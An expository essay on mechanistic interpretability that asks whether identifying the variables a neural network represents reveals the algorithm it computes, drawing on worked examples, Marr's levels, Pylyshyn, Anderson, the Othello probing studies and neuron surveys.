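# Variables and algorithms in neural networks: whether knowing what a model represents reveals how it computes

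## What can be read from a neural network: activations, weights, variables and algorithms

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its input is numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes for pieces of text. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer's numbers serve as the answer, such as a label for the photograph or a prediction of the next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets this arithmetic by adjusting the network's internal settings over many examples until the answers are good. Engineers can therefore print out every operation in a finished network and still have little idea how it solves its task.

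Interpretability research tries to close that gap. The part that studies the network's internals is usually called "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, who wanted to distinguish this work from methods that only highlight which pixels mattered to an output. They count four current uses of the term. The strictest requires a claim about causes, while a looser one covers any description of a model's internals, so readers can infer little about a study's findings from the label alone.

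Researchers may find which quantities a network computes on the way to its answer, or they may find the steps that compute those quantities and turn them into the answer. "Variable interpretability" and "algorithm interpretability" are convenient names for these two achievements, though neither is standard. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) has the closest published pair of terms, dividing the field into semantic interpretation (what a model represents) and algorithmic interpretation (what operations it performs on those representations).

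### Layers, activations and weights

In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

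Take a toy network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two neurons:

$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$.

| Inputs $(a, b)$ | Weighted sums | After ReLU $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 3 and −3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (2, 6) | −4 and 4 | (0, 4) | 4 |

The values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which differ between the rows, are activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes one input. The multipliers (+1 and −1 for the first neuron, −1 and +1 for the second), which are the same in both rows, are weights. Training fixes the weights, and they determine how the network computes each activation from earlier ones.

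This network calculates the distance between two numbers, $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is larger, the first neuron holds the excess, $a - b$. This excess is an intermediate variable because it depends on the input, the activations encode it, and it lies between input and output. An algorithm is a set of such variables and the steps that compute each from earlier ones. Here, the algorithm would be to find how much $a$ exceeds $b$ and how much $b$ exceeds $a$, then add the two amounts.

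One could also describe the same network more finely, multiplication by multiplication, or more coarsely, as "subtract and drop the sign". All three descriptions are true, but they differ in grain, meaning which operations count as single steps. A claim to have found "the" algorithm of a network makes sense only at a stated grain. At the finest grain, the algorithm of any network is already known, since it is the list of all the arithmetic. Davies and Khakzar point out that without further interpretation of a trained network, a researcher can only name the raw vectors as the representation and the whole forward calculation as the algorithm, which is correct but explains nothing.

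### Attention and the residual stream

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that much later work relies on. Each token starts as a fixed vector, its embedding. The model then applies many blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of layer in the toy example, which applies a nonlinearity to weighted sums. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

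The residual stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because the stream is only a sum, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight", which measures how strongly the early layer directly affects the later one, even with many layers in between.

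MLP layers work on each token separately. Attention is what moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and a head's output at position $i$ is

$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights. The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head computes these shares by comparing the vectors at the two positions, using two further weight matrices, and then scaling the results so that they sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable parts. $A$ settles which tokens the information comes from, and $W_O W_V$ settles what information moves and in what form it arrives. (Engineers often call the entries of $A$ "attention weights". They change with every input, so in the sense used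 here they are activations.)

This design makes transformers awkward to read. If someone rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly the same, but every coordinate would hold a different number. So there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything in particular, and we have to find the meaningful directions some other way.

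### Features, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers call such a meaningful direction a feature. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes as a particular combination of neurons, and it is the usual candidate for an intermediate variable. Features are hard to define precisely, and Olah considers several definitions in his 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. "A property people can put into words" excludes anything humans lack a concept for. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats would count as a feature just as much as cars would. Olah leans towards "the independent units that a representation decomposes into", though he admits that this is less precise.

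Some neurons represent a single feature, but others represent several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. This makes the weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

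Researchers often use two tools to find features, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. Given the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", for example, it might predict from each token's vector whether the word is a noun or a verb. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers don't have to choose variables in advance, and they label an entry afterward by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Davies and Khakzar cite a dictionary of up to 34 million entries for one of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it.

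*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches that work in opposite directions. With a probe, a researcher starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it. In reverse engineering, which includes work with sparse autoencoders, the researcher first splits the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. The immediate result of either approach, when it succeeds, is a variable.

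A circuit is meant to explain how a network computes. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out some task. The best-known example in language models involves induction heads. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the circuit finds the earlier "Durs", attends to the token after it and predicts "ley". This is only part of a procedure. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account of the path from input to output would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it.

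### The network as a compiled program

A compiler turns a programmer's readable code into a binary, a long file of machine instructions without variable names or comments. Reverse engineers try to turn the binary back into something a person can follow. Olah proposes that interpretability is the same job. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable, that is, a place in memory with a meaning. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) make an earlier version of the comparison in *Visualizing Weights*, and add that access to the numbers is hardly the problem. Neuroscientists would very much like to know the strength of every connection in a brain. In an artificial network, researchers can look up every weight and activation,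 but finding out what the numbers represent is hard.

Olah gives the example of a single line of code, `y = x + 5`. To understand it, a reader has to know both what `x` and `y` stand for and what the line does with them. The meaning of `x` and `y` ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses them, but Olah still puts variables first and calls finding them arguably "the central task". Olah argues that there are far too many possible images for anyone to understand a network by tabulating what it does with each one. Code avoids this problem because it is a finite description of what happens on every input. But people can read code only after they have divided memory into pieces that make sense on their own, and Olah finds the idea of reading a program without such pieces "terrifying".

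Olah states the same ordering in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition). He describes a recipe "in two not at all easy steps", which are correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights connecting them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their work on Claude models in nearly the same terms, with features first and then the circuits through which they interact, but they use learned features instead of raw neurons as the building blocks.

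One of the 2020 slides shows the result of stopping after the first step. It lists variables, including `is_window`, `is_wheel` and `is_car`, and sets each equal to three question marks in place of the expression that computes it. Voss and colleagues looked at the weights and found part of the missing expression for the car neuron, which responds broadly to windows above wheels. This can't be inferred from the three names, because a network that only checked for wheels and windows anywhere in the picture could have variables with the same names.

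So the recipe treats the two achievements as separate, and it leaves open how much the first helps with the second. Olah and colleagues were hopeful, asking that if researchers understand the features in two neighbouring layers, "shouldn't we also be able to understand the connections between them?" The argument for this is that once every unit means one thing, each weight connects two known things, so a reader can study the weights one at a time.

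*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later paper from the same research tradition, examines a single-layer transformer and finds large virtual weights that serve no purpose. The largest direct one from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such weights are a by-product of passing many connections through a narrow residual stream. Although this weight connects two understandable tokens, it would be wrong to read it as a step in the algorithm.

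### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist Marr (1982) drew the same distinction decades earlier in the study of the brain. He argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits how people think prices should combine. For instance, buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not change the total. The middle level is how the register adds, which involves a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on them. A register might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

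The division into levels is not firmly fixed. Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, including an extra one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. That fits Olah's comparison, in which the weights are both the program and the numbers that the machine multiplies.

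Marr's middle level matters most here because it combines representation and algorithm. Marr had good reason to group them, since a representation affects which operations are easy. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary does the same for powers of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. But Marr also noted that several algorithms are often possible for the same representation, so knowing the representation does not necessarily reveal the algorithm. Marr was referring to the representation of inputs and outputs. In a network with many layers, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the question of representation arises again at every layer. Davies and Khakzar divide the middle level into semantic interpretation, which concerns representation, and algorithmic interpretation, which concerns the algorithm.

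Marr had a practical test for whether a discovery reveals an algorithm or only a variable, which was whether it lets us program the same ability. By the 1970s physiologists had reported cells in the visual cortex that seemed to respond to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book, Marr accepts this discovery but notes that "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one". Olah's talk reports a case that comes close to passing the test. He and his colleagues wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to create artificial curve detectors, and found that these closely imitate the curve detectors produced by training. They could write the program because they had worked out how the original weights assemble a curve from lines and simpler curves, beyond knowing that the neurons detect curves.

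## Why a list of variables only narrows down the algorithm

Finding the largest of four numbers is a simple enough task that we can list the candidate algorithms and count how many remain possible after each discovery. Suppose a network always outputs the largest of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and each step of its computation takes two numbers and keeps the larger. Three steps are enough, and there are 15 ways to arrange them. In three of these, the network compares two separate pairs and then compares the larger number from each. In the other twelve, it compares one pair and then brings in the remaining numbers one at a time.

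Now a researcher finds $m = \max(a,b)$ in the activations. That is real progress, since it rules out 12 of the 15 procedures. These remain:

- $\max(m, \max(c,d))$
- $\max(\max(m,c), d)$
- $\max(\max(m,d), c)$

The researcher could overwrite $m$ with another value and watch the output. On the input (3, 7, 5, 2), changing $m$ from 7 to 9 makes the output 9, and changing it to 1 makes the output 5. This confirms that the network uses $m$, but it can't show which of the three procedures the network follows, because each outputs the largest of $m$, $c$ and $d$ whatever the value of $m$.

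To get further, the researcher needs another variable and also a suitable input:

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $m$ | $\max(c,d)$ | $\max(m,c)$ | $\max(m,d)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7, 5, 2) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, 7, 8, 2) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

If some part of the network holds a 5 on the upper input, it might encode $\max(c,d)$ but can't encode $\max(m,c)$, which is 7. On the lower input both variables are 8, so the same measurement can't distinguish them. No single input can separate all three procedures. The largest of $m$, $c$ and $d$ is the maximum of both pairs that include it, so two of the three candidate variables are always equal.

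Even a full list of variables can leave open which variables feed into which. A network may compute something it never uses. Suppose the activations encode both $\max(c,d)$ and $\max(m,c)$, which would take one more step than any of the 15 procedures needs. The network could then compute the output correctly from $m$ and $\max(c,d)$, from $\max(m,c)$ and $d$, or from $\max(m,c)$ and $\max(c,d)$.

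### Inside a single step

Suppose the researcher settles all of this and knows every pairwise maximum and how they connect. The network still has no built-in operation for taking a maximum. It has to build one from weighted sums and ReLUs, and it can do so in more than one way:

$\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$

$\max(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big)$

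The upper formula starts from $b$ and adds the amount, if any, by which $a$ exceeds it. The lower one averages the two numbers and adds half the distance between them, using the same two neurons as the toy network that computed a distance. For $a = 3$ and $b = 7$, they give $7 + 0$ and $(10 + 0 + 4)/2$, both equal to 7. Each of the three steps can use either formula, so there are $2^3 = 8$ versions of the procedure even when every pairwise maximum is known. If the researcher has found only $m$, there are 24.

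The versions agree on every input, but they can respond differently when someone edits the network. For example, suppose $a = 7$ and $b = 4$, and we force the neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ to zero. The upper formula then gives 4, and the lower one gives 5.5. So to predict what an edit will do, we have to know which formula the network uses.

So a list of variables can fall short in two ways. It may omit some variables or how they are connected, which is why three procedures remained possible after $m$ was found. Or it may be complete at the level of pairwise maxima but not show how the network computes each maximum, which is why there were eight versions.

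### Who decides what counts as one step?

A good reply is that any algorithm is described at some level of detail, and someone who knows every pairwise maximum and the wiring already knows the algorithm at that level. On this view, the inside of a step is only more intermediate variables, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Finding those too would reduce the eight versions to one, so algorithm interpretability would be variable interpretability done thoroughly.

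A list of a network's variables doesn't specify how the network connects them or what operations it applies to them. Suppose the known variables are $a$, $b$ and $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. The network could compute $b + r$, which is the larger of $a$ and $b$, or $a - r$, which is the smaller, and the list would be the same. A finer list could include variables inside each step, so whether a gap counts as a missing variable or an unexamined step depends on how finely we describe the network. But we would still need to know how the network combines the finer variables.

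The regress ends at the individual multiplications, additions and ReLUs, but a description at that level explains nothing, as Davies and Khakzar pointed out. Any useful account therefore stops earlier and treats some group of these operations as a single step.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that how far to break an algorithm into steps should depend on the system under study. *Constraining Functional Architecture* (Pylyshyn, 1984), a chapter on computer models of the mind, defines two programs as weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Judging strong equivalence requires knowing the "functional architecture", the basic operations that the system provides. Pylyshyn later gave the example of a calculator in his lecture notes, *What is Cognitive Science?* It may take longer to compute the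 logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet be especially quick with the logarithm of 1. Explaining this requires describing the calculator's method, including whether some answers are stored in advance.

Under Pylyshyn's rule, a basic operation must not pass through any further representational state. Evidence of such a state partway through a step therefore means the step isn't basic, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. Pylyshyn cites research on children's subtraction, which looks simple, but psychologists had to postulate many detailed sub-procedures to account for the children's mistakes. For the maximum network, the rule favours the finer description, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ represents how far $a$ exceeds $b$.

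He also proposed a test in which two systems that run the same algorithm should use time or memory that varies with the input in the same way. A machine that can fetch table entries directly takes about the same number of steps to look up a name however long the table is. On a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape one symbol at a time, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Under this test, a fixed sequence of operations may count as one step, but a loop that runs longer for some inputs may not.

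That test was sensible for people, whose reaction times psychologists can measure. It is nearly useless for the maximum network, which does the same amount of arithmetic whichever four numbers it receives. This would be true under all 15 procedures and every version of each, so the test could not distinguish them. Pylyshyn proposed the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for strong equivalence.

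### Sameness depends on the purpose

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that there is no satisfactory precise rule for deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Given 4 and 14, it divides 14 by 4, gets remainder 2, then divides 4 by 2, gets remainder 0, and stops. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, so 14 becomes 10, then 6, then 2, after which 4 becomes 2.

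Most mathematicians would call both the subtraction and division versions the Euclidean algorithm. Yet the subtraction version is slower, and a child who can't divide could carry it out. The choice of programming language can hide the difference between them. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. A researcher who describes a network entirely in multiplications and additions loses similar distinctions.

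Blass and colleagues write their programs in a formalism that specifies what each step achieves but deliberately leaves open how. In one of their examples, a decision tree has 63 yes-or-no questions, but each run needs the answers to only six. One program could look up those six answers as it goes, while another could look up all 63 and then consult an enormous table. If the whole calculation counts as one step, the two programs are equivalent in the formalism. If the amount of work matters, the programmer has to rewrite both programs so that the recorded state includes the work.

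A chain of other programs connects the two, each looking up one more answer in advance than the one before. Each neighbouring pair seems to differ only in bookkeeping, yet the two ends look like different algorithms. This is a problem if "the same algorithm" is an equivalence relation, because the relation would then be transitive, and the two ends would have to be the same algorithm too.

They conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness between algorithms serves a purpose. Someone programming a phone may care a great deal about memory, while a mathematician who uses an algorithm in a proof cares about the underlying idea. In the maximum network, the two formulas for $\max(a,b)$ are the same algorithm for a reader who wants to know which numbers the network compares, but different algorithms for someone about to edit its neurons.

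Claims about algorithms can still be true or false once a researcher has chosen a level of detail. At the level of pairwise maxima, the network either computes its answer by way of $\max(c,d)$ or it doesn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They conclude that how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined. The example supports this conclusion at any fixed level of detail, but it doesn't single out one level as the network's own.

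### Trading representation for process

An argument from 1970s psychology puts the variables in doubt as well as the steps. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right, because a theory must specify both a representation and the processes that work on it before it can predict any behaviour. If the representation is changed, a suitable change in the processes can keep the predictions the same.

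The proof is short. Suppose a theory has a process $E$ that turns a stimulus into an internal state, a process $T$ that turns one internal state into another, and a process $D$ that turns a state into a response. A rival theory uses different internal states, and a function $f$ translates the original states into the rival ones. As long as $f$ loses no distinctions and a computer could run it in both directions, the rival can use

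$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$ and $D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$.

The imitating system translates its state into the original system's form, carries out the original step, and translates the result back into its own form. It goes through matching stages and gives the same responses. It can also match the original's reaction times if it works fast enough to make up for the time spent translating.

Anderson discusses an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid in small steps until it is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind stores a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and Anderson shows how to build processes that make this theory predict the same behavior as the picture theory. The roundabout translation is needed only to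 prove that a rival theory exists. Anderson found a simpler process in every case he looked at.

Hayes-Roth quickly objected, in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Pylyshyn replied to Anderson that in every science, a finite set of observations fits an unlimited number of theories, including some in which the earth is flat, and that scientists look for the theory that captures the most general regularities. He added that reaction times are evidence about the process, and that a model would explain nothing if it merely calculated the right times as a second output.

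Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reaches a related conclusion, that research into the mind's procedures must be done together with research into the brain. Interpretability researchers have the equivalent of physiological data from the start, since they can read and change every activation. Anderson's argument is therefore much weaker for neural networks, because two theories that predict the same behaviour can still predict different activations.

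The translation trick is one of two things that survive, though. Rotating a transformer's residual stream and its matrices together, which leaves the outputs unchanged, is exactly Anderson's construction, with the rotation as $f$. Anderson said that when the operations of two systems correspond so closely, the distinction between them becomes almost meaningless.

A claim about what a network represents is incomplete without a claim about what the network does with it. For example, a network might never form $m = \max(a,b)$. It could keep $a$, $b$ and a marker for which is larger, and later steps could use the marker to select the right number. A flexible enough probe would still find $m$, but the network's procedure would differ from one that forms $m$.

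### Comparing two networks without stating their algorithm

It might be easier to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm than to say which algorithm they run. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test this without describing the algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

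For the test, the researchers first make variants of each network by finding and altering components that don't matter for the task, which they reason leaves the algorithm unchanged. They then compare networks by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's and back. In each round, they check whether a network resembles its own variant at least as closely as it resembles the other network, then repeat the check for the other network. If the two share an algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time. If each always resembles its own variant more, the algorithms presumably differ. The resulting score, which they call congruity, runs from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable).

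They first tested it on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high for similarity. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs from different groups averaged 0.01. The four sorting procedures all begin by sorting the list but check the result in different ways. One, for example, checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. Networks that share a major variable but use it differently therefore score as partly alike.

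Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models. The models had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct continuation is "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that the two families solve this task differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuit studies, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and it is unclear why. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion.

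They also measured how closely next-word prediction in GPT-2 resembles labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

The test still depends on the level of detail at which researchers describe each network. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level, then any two networks with the same outputs on a task have equivalent interpretations, because the coarsest description, "compute the answer from the input", fits both. They therefore have to fix a level of detail, and in practice they do this by choosing which components to alter when they make the variants.

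Two networks can also have matching activations but compute a step differently, as the two formulas for $\max(a,b)$ show. The averaging formula uses an extra neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, but this always equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b - a$. So if both networks still carry $a$ and $b$, a linear transformation can convert either network's activations exactly into the other's. The networks are identical by that measure, even though setting $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ to zero in both makes one output 4 and the other 5.5.

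## Reading variables out of activations: what probes and neuron surveys show

In the maximum network, the researcher found $m$ in the activations. Finding a variable in a trained network takes much more work, and the most direct method is to train a probe. For a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vector $x$ at one layer each time, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot x + c$ predicts the variable. If the predictions are also accurate on new inputs, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

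Later layers might never use a variable that a probe can read from the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where properties such as tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still read the tense from the activations. A successful probe also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the variable or, if later layers do use it, what they do with it.

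A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper compares these to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistics picked out parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Probes can succeed on an untrained network because it still passes a scrambled version of its input forward, and a probe can learn to unscramble some of it. A sensible safeguard is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results.

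### A transformer and an Othello board

The best-known success of probing involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

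Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million randomly generated games, without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, trained another model without any games that began with it, and tested that model on those games. Its top predictions were still almost always legal.

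They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than the quarter or so they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, though on the untrained network it did no better than the linear probes. So the trained network's activations encoded the board, but apparently not in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

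Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a model trained on Othello games represents the board linearly. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. Because the same model plays both sides, a disc's owner is more useful than its color for predicting a legal move.

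The change of labels matters so much because colour is the product of ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot recover that product from its factors. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. Then ownership is $r = st$, which is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", and colour is $s = rt$. Suppose the activations encode $r$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe for colour then needs a sum $\alpha r + \beta t + c$ that is positive when $r$ and $t$ agree and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases where they agree gives $2c > 0$, and adding the two where they differ gives $2c < 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe can recover colour from these two directions, however much data it is trained on.

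A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself. The 1.7% result showed that the activations contained the information, but it was misleading about the variable because the probe was carrying out a step that the network didn't need. Both accounts support the claim that the network represents the board, but only the later one identified the form that the rest of the network could easily use.

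Both teams also edited the encoded board and saw the predicted moves change to match, which is evidence that the model uses the encoding. A probe can't provide that evidence. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg noticed that near the end of a game, the model often had the legal moves right before it had finished computing the board. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so they suggested that the model may have a second, simpler method that mostly checks which squares are empty. A model can represent a variable accurately and use it on most inputs, yet still have another way to get the answer.

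### How the network computes the board

A programmer would compute an Othello position by replaying the game. For each move, the program would check all eight directions from the new disc and flip any trapped line, using the same few lines of code for every square. An eight-layer transformer can't replay up to 60 moves this way, because each step would need to read the previous step's result from an earlier layer, and there are only eight layers. It must use a different method, which the probes didn't reveal.

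*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an interim report by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues, took up that question and found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when someone has just played A4, the square at the left end of a row, and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A neuron in the previous layer suppresses this rule if B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

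It isn't even a correct rule of Othello, because if A4 was a legal move due to a diagonal, and no disc of the same colour lies further along the row, nothing in the row flips. Other parts of the network have to outweigh the mistake. Consistent with this, the researchers saw the encoding of the board repeatedly strengthen and weaken from layer to layer instead of settling.

The step from board to legal moves looked similar. Some neurons in the middle and later layers detected particular arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. They did so with F1 scores above 0.99, on a scale that counts both misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. Others became active at certain stages of the game, whatever the moves had been. The researchers could not rule out that a single compact algorithm was running alongside the rules, but their best guess was that there was only the "bag". (Later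 researchers found heuristics in language-model arithmetic too.)

Probes could reach 99% accuracy whether the model uses a compact procedure or a thousand local rules. A general procedure for flipping discs should work on any position, while a collection of local rules should do worse on unusual positions, where the training games gave it little practice. The probe results alone therefore can't show when the model would fail.

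Later work raises doubts about how complete the encoded board is. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The resulting boards often contained errors but tended to allow the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that the models had learned to track what matters for legality more than the position itself. The result is somewhat at odds with the high probe accuracy, but the tests differ because a probe reads a fixed network, while further training shows how readily the network adapts what it has learned to a new task.

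### Surveying a whole model, neuron by neuron

The Othello researchers knew which variable to look for, but nobody has a list of the variables to look for in a language model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, still chose features in advance, but they limited each probe to $k$ neurons and varied $k$ to see how concentrated each feature was. At $k = 1$, the probe uses a single neuron. In a neuron survey, researchers instead start with the neurons, taking them one at a time and trying to identify what each responds to.

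The first neuron surveys were discouraging. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and co-authored *Zoom In*, has changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for messy neurons.

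The central figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They count "poles" instead of whole neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product

$\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$

and $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the same input. Unlike a ReLU, this can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Each sign is a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that some 2–4% are not yet understood.

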